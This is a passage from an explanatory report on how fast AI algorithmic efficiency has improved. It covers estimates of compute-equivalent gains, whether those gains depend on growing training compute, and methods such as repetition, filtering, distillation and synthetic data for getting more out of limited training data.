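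Developers also publish little about how much compute post-training takes, so a model that went through a lot of it can appear to have used less compute than it did. The 2024 study could instead understate progress, because it measured only pre-training and missed any gains from better post-training. Some of the difference between its 3-fold estimate and the later 10-fold estimate may therefore be real. Ho thinks progress may have sped up in recent years, but he isn't sure.

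Finally, developers can train models specifically for the benchmarks, so a later model may match an earlier one's score with less compute and still be worse at practical work. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

### Catching up is easier than getting ahead

Scher explicitly estimates catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability already reached. This measure is right for estimating how soon smaller developers will have today's best capabilities. But if compute growth slows, the relevant question is how much further the best models can advance on the compute available, and catch-up rates probably overstate that.

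Distillation is one reason that efficiency gains in matching existing models may not carry over to building better ones. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation might let another developer match the resulting model with 10²⁴ FLOP, which would count as a tenfold efficiency gain. But it would not help anyone use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model better than any that exists, because there is no better model to learn from. Developers trying to match an existing model also know in advance that its capability is achievable, and often know roughly how to achieve it.

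The starting point can also be misleading, because the first model to reach a level of performance may have been inefficient. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. OpenAI probably already had better methods than xAI when Grok 4 came out, so the fivefold saving doesn't measure one month of progress. If it did, the annual improvement would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

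The 2025 paper is more relevant to a slowdown because it considers progress with training compute held fixed. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 depending on the Llama family. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year in total. If compute for the best models had stopped growing, capability would therefore have kept rising at a little over half its actual speed, with a range of a fifth to nine-tenths.

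A direct check of this estimate compared models from different dates that used nearly the same compute. The median gain was about 0.4 units a year, with results ranging from 0.1 to 1.6. The later models could have learned from larger ones, so these gains probably include some catch-up progress. Both figures also assume that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate if compute stopped growing, and there was not enough data to test that assumption.

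### The argument that algorithms have improved slowly

A tenfold efficiency gain every year is hard to reconcile with how little the algorithms behind language models seem to have changed. Ho himself points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, are almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet their algorithms don't look that different.

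In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes estimates that, leaving aside the transformer and well-chosen settings for it, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Byrnes studies AI safety and says he has no experience of training language models. He allows up to 3-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Five smaller changes tested by Gundlach and colleagues add less than 1.5-fold, and he guesses another 2-fold for tricks they did not test. Multiplied together, these come to about 9-fold.

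On this view, the 2024 study finds an eight-month halving time mostly because it counts the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales as new algorithmic progress. One reader objected that the data since 2018 include models of many different sizes, so the fit should in principle separate the effects of compute and time. The reader conceded that the two are so strongly correlated that the results are very noisy.

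Byrnes also doubts a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that better algorithms improve efficiency about fourfold a year. Over seven years, that would be a 16,000-fold improvement. Byrnes suspects that the figure counts some gains twice. For example, if a company buys more chips and its utilisation falls from 60 to 40 percent of their peak speed, engineers who bring it back to 60 percent could claim a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while an outside observer would see only added compute. Other readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average since 2018.

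The main objection to Byrnes's estimate is that the experiments behind it covered very few innovations. A commenter counted six, compared with more than 40 that the field has produced. Many of the others appear in published models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The commenter credited one of them, the optimiser Muon, with about a twofold saving. The commenter had Claude write most of this list, and it is not a measurement. The savings may overlap, and nobody has tested the whole set together. But one of the researchers behind the experiments confirmed that they covered innovations only up to the first half of 2023, and said that several later ones were important. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how fast algorithms have improved since then. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5-fold to 10-fold after the first round of comments.

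Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as algorithmic efficiency. Byrnes puts better training data in a separate category, but agrees that it has improved models and reduced the compute they need. As used here, the term includes better training data.

The falling cost of reproducing GPT-2 shows how much this matters. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy puts the original cost in 2019 at about $43,000. His own program, nanochat, now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes offers a guess at how it might break down:

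| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 1.26× |
| Engineering for the particular hardware | 2.5× | 1.14× |
| Better data | 8× | 1.35× |
| Total | 600× | 2.5× |

Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the operations needed for training. Together they account for a 40-fold reduction, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is below Ho's 80 percent interval. The split is guesswork, though, and GPT-2 was a very small model by current standards. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, at much greater compute, gave 2-fold to 5-fold a year. A higher rate is expected there if efficiency gains grow with scale, but the two comparisons also use different tests, and gpt-oss-20b benefited from training to reason.

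## Whether efficiency gains depend on growing compute

The estimates of a threefold to tenfold yearly gain in efficiency all come from a period when developers were also multiplying their training compute. The transformer's lead over the LSTM widens as compute grows, which suggests that part of the gain may depend on that growth. That part would disappear if compute stopped growing.

### Constant and growing gains

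Suppose that an old and a new training method both follow power laws. With compute C, the old method brings the loss to a/C^p above the floor, and the new method brings it to b/C^q above the floor. At a given loss L, the compute-equivalent gain is

$$G(L) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(L)}{C_{\text{new}}(L)}$$

Substituting the two power laws gives the gain as a function of the new method's compute:

$$G = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/p} C_{\text{new}}^{\,q/p\,-\,1}$$

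If p and q are equal, the compute term cancels and the gain is the same at every scale (scale-independent). If they differ, the gain is scale-dependent. It grows with compute when q is larger than p and shrinks when q is smaller.

### Testing one change at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an older or alternative version. After retuning the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters, they measured how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

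No single change gave a twofold gain. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from applying normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. Replacing an older optimiser with AdamW gave a 1.67-fold gain. Rotary position encoding, which represents each token's position in the text, gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold. Changing the schedule for adjusting the learning rate during training made less than a 5 percent difference.

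The gains also did not multiply. Based on the separate tests, four changes made to the transformer after 2017 should together have given a 3.55-fold gain. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute. They suggest that the parts of a design suit one another, so an old part does more harm in a modern model than it did in its original one. Adding up the published savings of dozens of separate innovations, as one of Byrnes's critics did, could therefore overstate progress considerably.

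### Transformers and LSTMs at different scales

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once. They trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a power law to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward.

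The fitted exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the formula above, the transformer's gain therefore grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. The modern transformer and the version with the four changes reversed had almost the same exponent, so the gain from those changes was roughly constant. The advantage of the Adam optimiser over the older method also appeared constant.

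| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9× | Within the experiments |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29× | Within the experiments |
| Compute levels of 2017 | 77× | Extrapolated |
| Compute levels of 2023 | 352× | Extrapolated, for an early transformer |

The first two figures replace the 6.3-fold and 26-fold gains in the first version of the paper. Estimating the gain directly from individual training runs, without the fitted curves, would give 5.9-fold at the higher loss.

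The other scale-dependent gain came from the rebalancing of parameters and data that produced Chinchilla. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised developers to put most of any extra compute into parameters. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla formula was right and calculated, without running experiments, how much more compute a developer would need if they followed the earlier advice. The two methods give similar results around the scale of Kaplan's experiments, but at larger scales the earlier one produces increasingly unbalanced models. At 2023 levels of compute, a developer using it would need 3.7 times as much compute to get the same performance.

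Many developers never revealed how they chose the size of their models, so how much of this gain they received is unknown. The gain also came from correcting a mistake, so a developer that already balances model size and training data well cannot get it again.

### The total gain, and how far it rests on extrapolation

Multiplying these gains together, along with a further 2.6-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models and the smaller changes, gives a total of 3,360-fold for 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The move from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000-fold is about 6.5 times as large. Better training data and better ways of cutting text into tokens might explain much of the difference, but Gundlach and colleagues left both out because the published estimates were too uncertain.

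The first version of the paper reported larger total gains, which still circulate. One was 21,400-fold for 2017 to 2025, which the current version has dropped. Another was 6,930-fold for 2012 to 2023, or 2.23-fold a year.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) used the older total, a 21,400-fold gain, to estimate how much slower progress would have been without growing compute. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold. Over eight years, efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. If the period began in 2012, when LSTMs like the one in the experiments were already available, the doubling times would be about 21 and 11 months. Fixing compute roughly halves the speed of progress in both cases. The true reduction may be larger, because the first version of the paper estimated only about a 20-fold gain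 at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Even the 155-fold gain comes mostly from the transformer. As Forethought points out, progress at fixed compute looks vastly slower without that one invention.

These totals depend on a long extrapolation. The largest experimental run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the 2023 estimate applies to models trained with about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, nearly five orders of magnitude more. Over that range, small errors in the exponents change the totals a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or from 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than nine orders of magnitude above the largest experimental run.

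The LSTM's exponent is the less reliable of the two. The transformer's exponent agrees with other studies, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and similar effort might have produced a steeper curve for LSTMs. Better settings could shrink the gap between the two architectures or change how it grows. The experiments give good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale among small models, but much weaker evidence of how large that advantage is in frontier models.

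### Progress measured against an old method

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. The first version of the paper illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same algorithms but more compute each year. Their efficiency gain grows about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, over which the paper assumes a constant twofold advantage.

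The second comparison is more useful for predicting what happens after a slowdown. Developers already use transformers, so their scaling curves include the steeper slope. A forecaster who adds a rate of progress measured against LSTMs to the benefit of more compute would count part of that benefit twice. The forecaster would also expect efficiency to keep improving at that rate after compute stopped growing, even though the rate had depended on compute growth.

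This problem is most serious for estimates that reach back before 2017. The 6-fold estimate from 2025 used the Llama models as its reference, and these are all transformers, so the replacement of LSTMs cannot explain its size. Recent progress must also have come from other sources, including better data and post-training. Some of those gains may also depend on scale, but nobody has measured them as carefully. Forethought cites later work suggesting that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, and considers it likely, though unproven, that reinforcement learning works better on larger models. It also cites a study in which filtering the training text helps at small scales but hurts with enough compute.

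### Evidence from a second set of experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also concluded that the most valuable innovations depend on scale. They classed an innovation as compute-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, with modest compute but helps a lot with more. They estimated most of the gains from published results. In the transformer's original translation tests, for example, a model trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as an older system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of about 23-fold. Another comparison gave a gain of about 50-fold. The innovations they classed as compute-independent, such as layer normalisation and rotary position encoding, gave about 1.7-fold each.

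Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, went further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, writing that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent innovations accounted for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain.

The team's own experiments do not establish this. The researchers trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They added one or more innovations to a baseline model. A gain below 1 means the innovation made training less efficient.

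| Innovation | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both of the above plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others. Sparse attention saves work by considering only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention reduces the memory needed to generate text. In the reported results, both went from harmful to roughly neutral as the model grew. This fits equally well with a benefit that increases with scale or a harm that fades and leaves no benefit. Multi-query attention is mainly meant to make a finished model more efficient to run, which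 the experiment did not measure. The researchers also did not test mixture-of-experts models or compare transformers with an older architecture, although these account for most of the gain they attribute to compute-dependent innovations.

The results for the compute-independent innovations were also unexpected. Their combined gain should have stayed about the same when the model roughly doubled in size, but it fell by almost half.

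The gains for the larger model also conflict with its reported losses. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention reached 3.535, both below the baseline's 3.542. Sanderson and colleagues defined the gain by how soon a method matches the baseline's final loss, so both methods should have had gains of at least 1. Judged by loss, sparse attention went from worse than the baseline in the smaller model to clearly better in the larger one. This could be a sign of scale dependence, but two model sizes so close together are too few to show a trend.

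Josephson's stronger claim also overlooks that an innovation can help more at large scales and still be easy to discover at small ones. The training run that demonstrated the transformer's advantage used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 150 million times less compute than Grok 4. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was already well ahead at the smallest scales. Researchers can also train several small models with a new method, fit a curve to the results and predict how the method will perform at larger scales.

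Josephson accepts that researchers might extrapolate in this way, but argues that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than was available a few years ago. If so, a company whose compute stopped growing could still run experiments of that size. It would have more trouble with methods whose benefits appear only at larger scales than it can test.

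### If compute stopped growing

If compute stopped growing, scale-dependent methods already in use would keep their present advantage, but it would stop increasing. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels. If compute had stopped growing then, developers would have kept that gain but missed the later rise into the hundreds.

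Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would make large gains harder to discover as well as harder to use. A method that starts to help only with ten times the available compute would look useless in tests, and researchers would probably abandon it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in an appendix, in which algorithmic progress favours large scales and therefore stagnates once compute stops growing.

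However, researchers may behave differently under those conditions than they have in the past. Cunningham and colleagues also note that laboratories may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they were scaling up. A company that expects to have several times as much compute next year has good reason to choose a method that will work best then, even if another would help more today. If its compute were fixed, the method that helps more today would be the better choice. Sanderson and colleagues likewise expect research to turn towards compute-independent methods if supplies of hardware or data level off. In that case, the record since 2017 would understate how much progress is possible at fixed compute.

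It understates progress by an unknown amount, because no one knows how many good methods researchers have passed over. DeepSeek is a partial example of a company working with limited access to advanced chips. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performs no better. But DeepSeek was catching up with existing models, and its methods included a mixture-of-experts design, which seems to work best at large scale.

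Forethought also raises the possibility that each new scale of compute makes new methods available. Researchers would then need time to explore them, especially while only a few companies can afford experiments at that scale. If compute levelled off after a large increase, researchers might find many methods that earlier researchers lacked the compute to test. Progress at fixed compute could then be faster than in the past, or slower if the new scale made few new methods available.

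If this argument is right, past progress is a less reliable guide to future progress, but there is no particular reason to expect progress to speed up. The argument also applies less to a lasting slowdown than to a pause after rapid growth, because slower growth in compute would make new scales available less often. A company could keep making gains for a while from methods it has not yet tested, but there are no estimates of how long.

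There is little direct evidence on whether efficiency keeps improving when compute is fixed. Ho and colleagues compared models with nearly equal compute and found continued improvement, but those models were developed while the field's compute for experiments was growing fast.

### Davidson's correction

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers how much the problem distorts forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster while compute stays roughly constant. Forecasters often judge whether this could happen by comparing past growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. If rising compute has inflated the growth in efficiency, the forecast will be too high.

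The distortion can be large over long periods. In one of Davidson's hypothetical examples, researchers discover a method that gives a 1.1-fold gain at small scale. Training runs then grow a thousandfold, and the gain rises to fourfold. Anyone who measured the method only at the end would credit the whole fourfold gain to algorithms.

Davidson thinks that AI companies measure progress over much shorter periods. Suppose that a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. From the scaling curve for its 2025 algorithms, the company estimates that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The measured gain is

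$$\frac{10^{26}}{3 \times 10^{25}} \approx 3.3$$

or about 3-fold, as Davidson rounds it. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company would train a model using the 2026 algorithms but only 10²⁵ FLOP. This model would be worse, and the 2025 algorithms might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it:

$$\frac{2.5 \times 10^{25}}{10^{25}} = 2.5$$

All these numbers are made up. The pace of capability growth depends on the logarithm of the gain, and a 2.5-fold gain is about three-quarters of a 3.3-fold gain on that scale, so progress in this example would slow noticeably but not come close to stopping.

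Davidson expects the real bias to be small because companies probably measure their progress every few months. If compute grows threefold a year, it grows only about 1.3-fold in three months, so a new method gets little extra benefit from scale before the company measures its gain. Davidson acknowledges that this is a guess about how often companies measure progress internally. Public estimates could still have a larger bias, since some cover a decade or more. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that researchers discovered the 2026 algorithms only because they had more compute for experiments.

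Companies could answer much of the question by publishing how well their new algorithms perform with the previous year's compute, and how much compute the older algorithms would need to match that result. Repeating the comparison over several years would show whether gains at fixed compute are shrinking. To find out whether compute also helped researchers discover the new algorithms, outsiders would need to know how large the experiments behind them were.

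## Getting more capability from limited data

The experiments with transformers and LSTMs changed the algorithm and kept the training text the same. Developers can also improve the text supply by training on the same text several times, choosing it more carefully or having models write more of it. Some of these methods save compute, but others use extra compute to get more out of scarce text, so they do little about a shortage of compute.

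Slower compute growth would also postpone the data shortage. By the earlier estimates, the largest training run of late 2026 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and developers would run out of high-quality human text at around 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They would reach that limit in a little over a year if compute grows fivefold a year, and in almost five years if it grows 1.5-fold a year.

### Repeating the same text

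One pass through the training text is called an epoch. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. They then replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number, D′:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The fitted value of R* was about 15, which gives these results:

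| Epochs | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 60 | 15.7 × U |
| No limit | 16 × U |

Training a model for four epochs on the same text works almost as well as training it once on four times as much text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained once on 178 billion. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, four times the tokens support four times the parameters and therefore 16 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is about 20 months of growth.

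More repetition can do harm in practice, although the formula predicts that it never does. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual training settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they chose the best number of epochs for each. The larger model was overfitting, meaning it had memorised details of the training text that didn't help it predict new text.

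Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the Chinchilla formula, counted repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. The penalty is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. In the most detailed version, each extra epoch does more damage than the one before.

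They tested the new formula against the older one with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute. The older formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller one (lower is better). Muennighoff and colleagues had advised developers to put most of their extra compute into more epochs, but this result suggests putting more of it into larger models.

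### Regularisation and ensembles

Weight decay, a well-known remedy for overfitting, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes memorising harder. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed over 30 times the usual amount, and with that setting the loss kept falling as the models grew. Lovelace and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 percent.

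Kim and colleagues also tried ensembles, training several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. They measured the benefit by how much more text the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3× |
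| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.2× |

The lower two rows are extrapolations to unlimited model size and, for the ensembles, an unlimited number of models. The best single model the team actually trained had a 2.1-fold gain, and an ensemble of five had a 3.75-fold gain.

The largest dataset in these tests had 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted curves suggest that the gains would stay about the same with more text, but the estimated stock of high-quality human text is almost 200,000 times larger than the largest dataset tested.

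A test on mathematical text was closer to normal practice. An ensemble of eight models, each based on Llama 3.2 3B and trained further on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. The team describes this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But about half of the ensemble's improvement over ordinary training on the 4 billion tokens came from using smaller batches and repeating the data, and the single model was trained without either change.

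These methods take a lot of compute. By the 6ND rule, the 1.4-billion-parameter model needed about 1,100 times as much compute as a Chinchilla-style run on the same 200 million tokens, and an ensemble multiplies that again. A developer short of compute could not train its largest model this way, but it might use these methods on a small, valuable collection of text.

### Diffusion language models

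Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage. The hidden tokens change each epoch, so the model trains on a somewhat different prediction task each time it sees the same text.

Early comparisons found a large advantage for diffusion when text was scarce. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that repeated training on 100 million tokens reduced the loss by 67 percent for diffusion models and 48 percent for autoregressive ones. For *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion model with a billion parameters on only a billion unique tokens. It scored over 33 percent on MMLU, which is poor but better than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

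Much of this advantage seems to have come from weak settings for the autoregressive models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the two models in the bottom row may be equally good. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes the gain to randomly hiding tokens rather than to diffusion itself, and finds that autoregressive models can match it with suitable regularisation.

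Xu and colleagues then hid some tokens during ordinary autoregressive training. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The method needs a second pass through the model for every batch, so it too uses extra compute to reduce the data needed.

### Filtering and mixing

A filter removes text that seems unlikely to help, such as spam, broken web pages or endless repetition. This saves compute for a developer that has more text than it can train on. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 models, trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens, did significantly better on eight tasks with filtered text than with a random sample.

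With enough compute, filtering the training data can make a model worse. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The strictest kept 2.1 percent of the text. They trained models of several sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, for as many epochs as were useful. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to match most of the filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five.

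Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to learn from bad text without disturbing what it learns from good text. They tested this by adding web documents with the words in random order to the training data. The 15-million-parameter model got worse, but the 330-million-parameter model improved with most of the amounts of scrambled text they tried. Scrambled text still shows which words tend to occur together, such as "Paris" and "France".

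They also estimated that a developer would need around 10³⁰ FLOP before training on the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens beat training on RefinedWeb, a filtered version that keeps about 13 percent of the text. That is 2,000 times the compute used for Grok 4. Starting from the trend value for late 2026, training compute would reach that level in about three and a half years if it grew fivefold a year, and in almost 14 years if it grew 1.5-fold a year. Slower compute growth would therefore keep filtering useful for longer.

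The 10³⁰ figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest sample had only 10 billion tokens. The experiments also left out mixture-of-experts models, synthetic text and post-training.

Developers can also supplement scarce text with code or text in another language. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the English training text with Python code and saw no decline in performance on 19 language tasks. Doubling the data by adding code and then training for four epochs would give eight times as many useful tokens. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites similar evidence that, for languages with little text, good text in another language can partly make up for the shortage.

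### Synthetic data and distillation

The simplest synthetic data is a paraphrase of existing text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the approach used for repetition by converting each paraphrased token into an equivalent amount of fresh text. Developers can also have models write new material. Microsoft's small Phi models were an early and influential example of how much such text could improve a model of a given size.

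DistilBERT, the early example of distillation, had 40 percent fewer parameters than its "teacher", the larger model whose output it learned from. A more recent teacher is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose output developers used to train several "students", all versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

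| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's output, and about 4 billion tokens of that output can be enough. The smallest student tested kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but little more than a third of its score on AIME. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by more than a hundredfold when measured by MATH alone, but only several-fold when measured by GPQA. Epoch AI guesses that the saving across a broad range of capabilities is also several-fold, but calls the evidence shoddy.

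These savings don't by themselves produce a better frontier model, because the company with the best model has no stronger teacher to use. The student learns to give each token the same probability as the teacher, so if it succeeds completely, it has the teacher's abilities and mistakes.

However, a student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model had a clearly lower loss than its teacher. Kim and colleagues link this to ensembling, since the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from the real text. The method may not work as well where text is plentiful.

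#### Learning from checked answers

Training on a model's own output can improve the most capable models more directly if there is a reliable way to separate good answers from bad ones. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) describes a common filter that keeps only the teacher model's solutions whose final answer matches the known answer. Developers can apply the same filter to the output of their best model.

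Suppose that the model solves a certain kind of problem in 5 percent of attempts. If it makes 50 independent attempts at one such problem, the chance of at least one correct solution is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

When a model's solutions can be checked, training it on the correct ones can teach it to succeed more often on the first attempt. These solutions are better than the model's typical output because the check adds information the model didn't have.

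This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. At a success rate of one in a million, 50 attempts would almost always all fail, leaving the model nothing to learn from. The check also has to be reliable, and one that looks only at the final answer can miss faulty reasoning. Reinforcement learning has concentrated on mathematics and programming because they have automatic checks that are easy to run, which many other kinds of work lack.

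### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that better data accounts for most of the gains that forecasters attribute to algorithms. His main example is Qwen3, which he says has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs vastly better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset, which is much closer to the tasks developers care about and includes synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

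Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data written or labelled by people, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he could tell. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Millidge makes exceptions for some algorithms, especially the methods behind reasoning models. He says that his argument rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by combining old and new training methods with old and new datasets, at the same compute, to see whether the methods or the data matter more.

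A post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, describes an experiment in which researchers took one public training method and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest dataset gave a 12-fold efficiency gain over the oldest, and the newest method gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

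The post describes the gains from method and data as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. But they seem to overlap a good deal when measured in compute. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

The experiment supports Millidge for small models, but there are reasons to expect a different split at the frontier. If Mohri and colleagues are right, filtering helps less as compute grows. Architectural improvements may also matter more at scale, because many of them keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that a small experiment cannot show. However, the researchers didn't test synthetic data or text written by experts, which could make data more important than they measured. They also tested the models on fairly easy English questions,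 which capture little of the benefit of a dataset rich in code or patents.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing explained most of the gain they could account for up to 2023. This does not necessarily contradict Millidge, because they measured how well models predict a fixed body of text, and data chosen to improve mathematics or coding would hardly show up in that measure. Their results also include the replacement of LSTMs, which happened before the period Millidge has in mind.

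A stronger objection is that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Epoch AI is unsure whether data can account for all of that progress. But it thinks data is a better explanation than scale-dependent algorithms for why capability kept improving in a year when training compute grew little.

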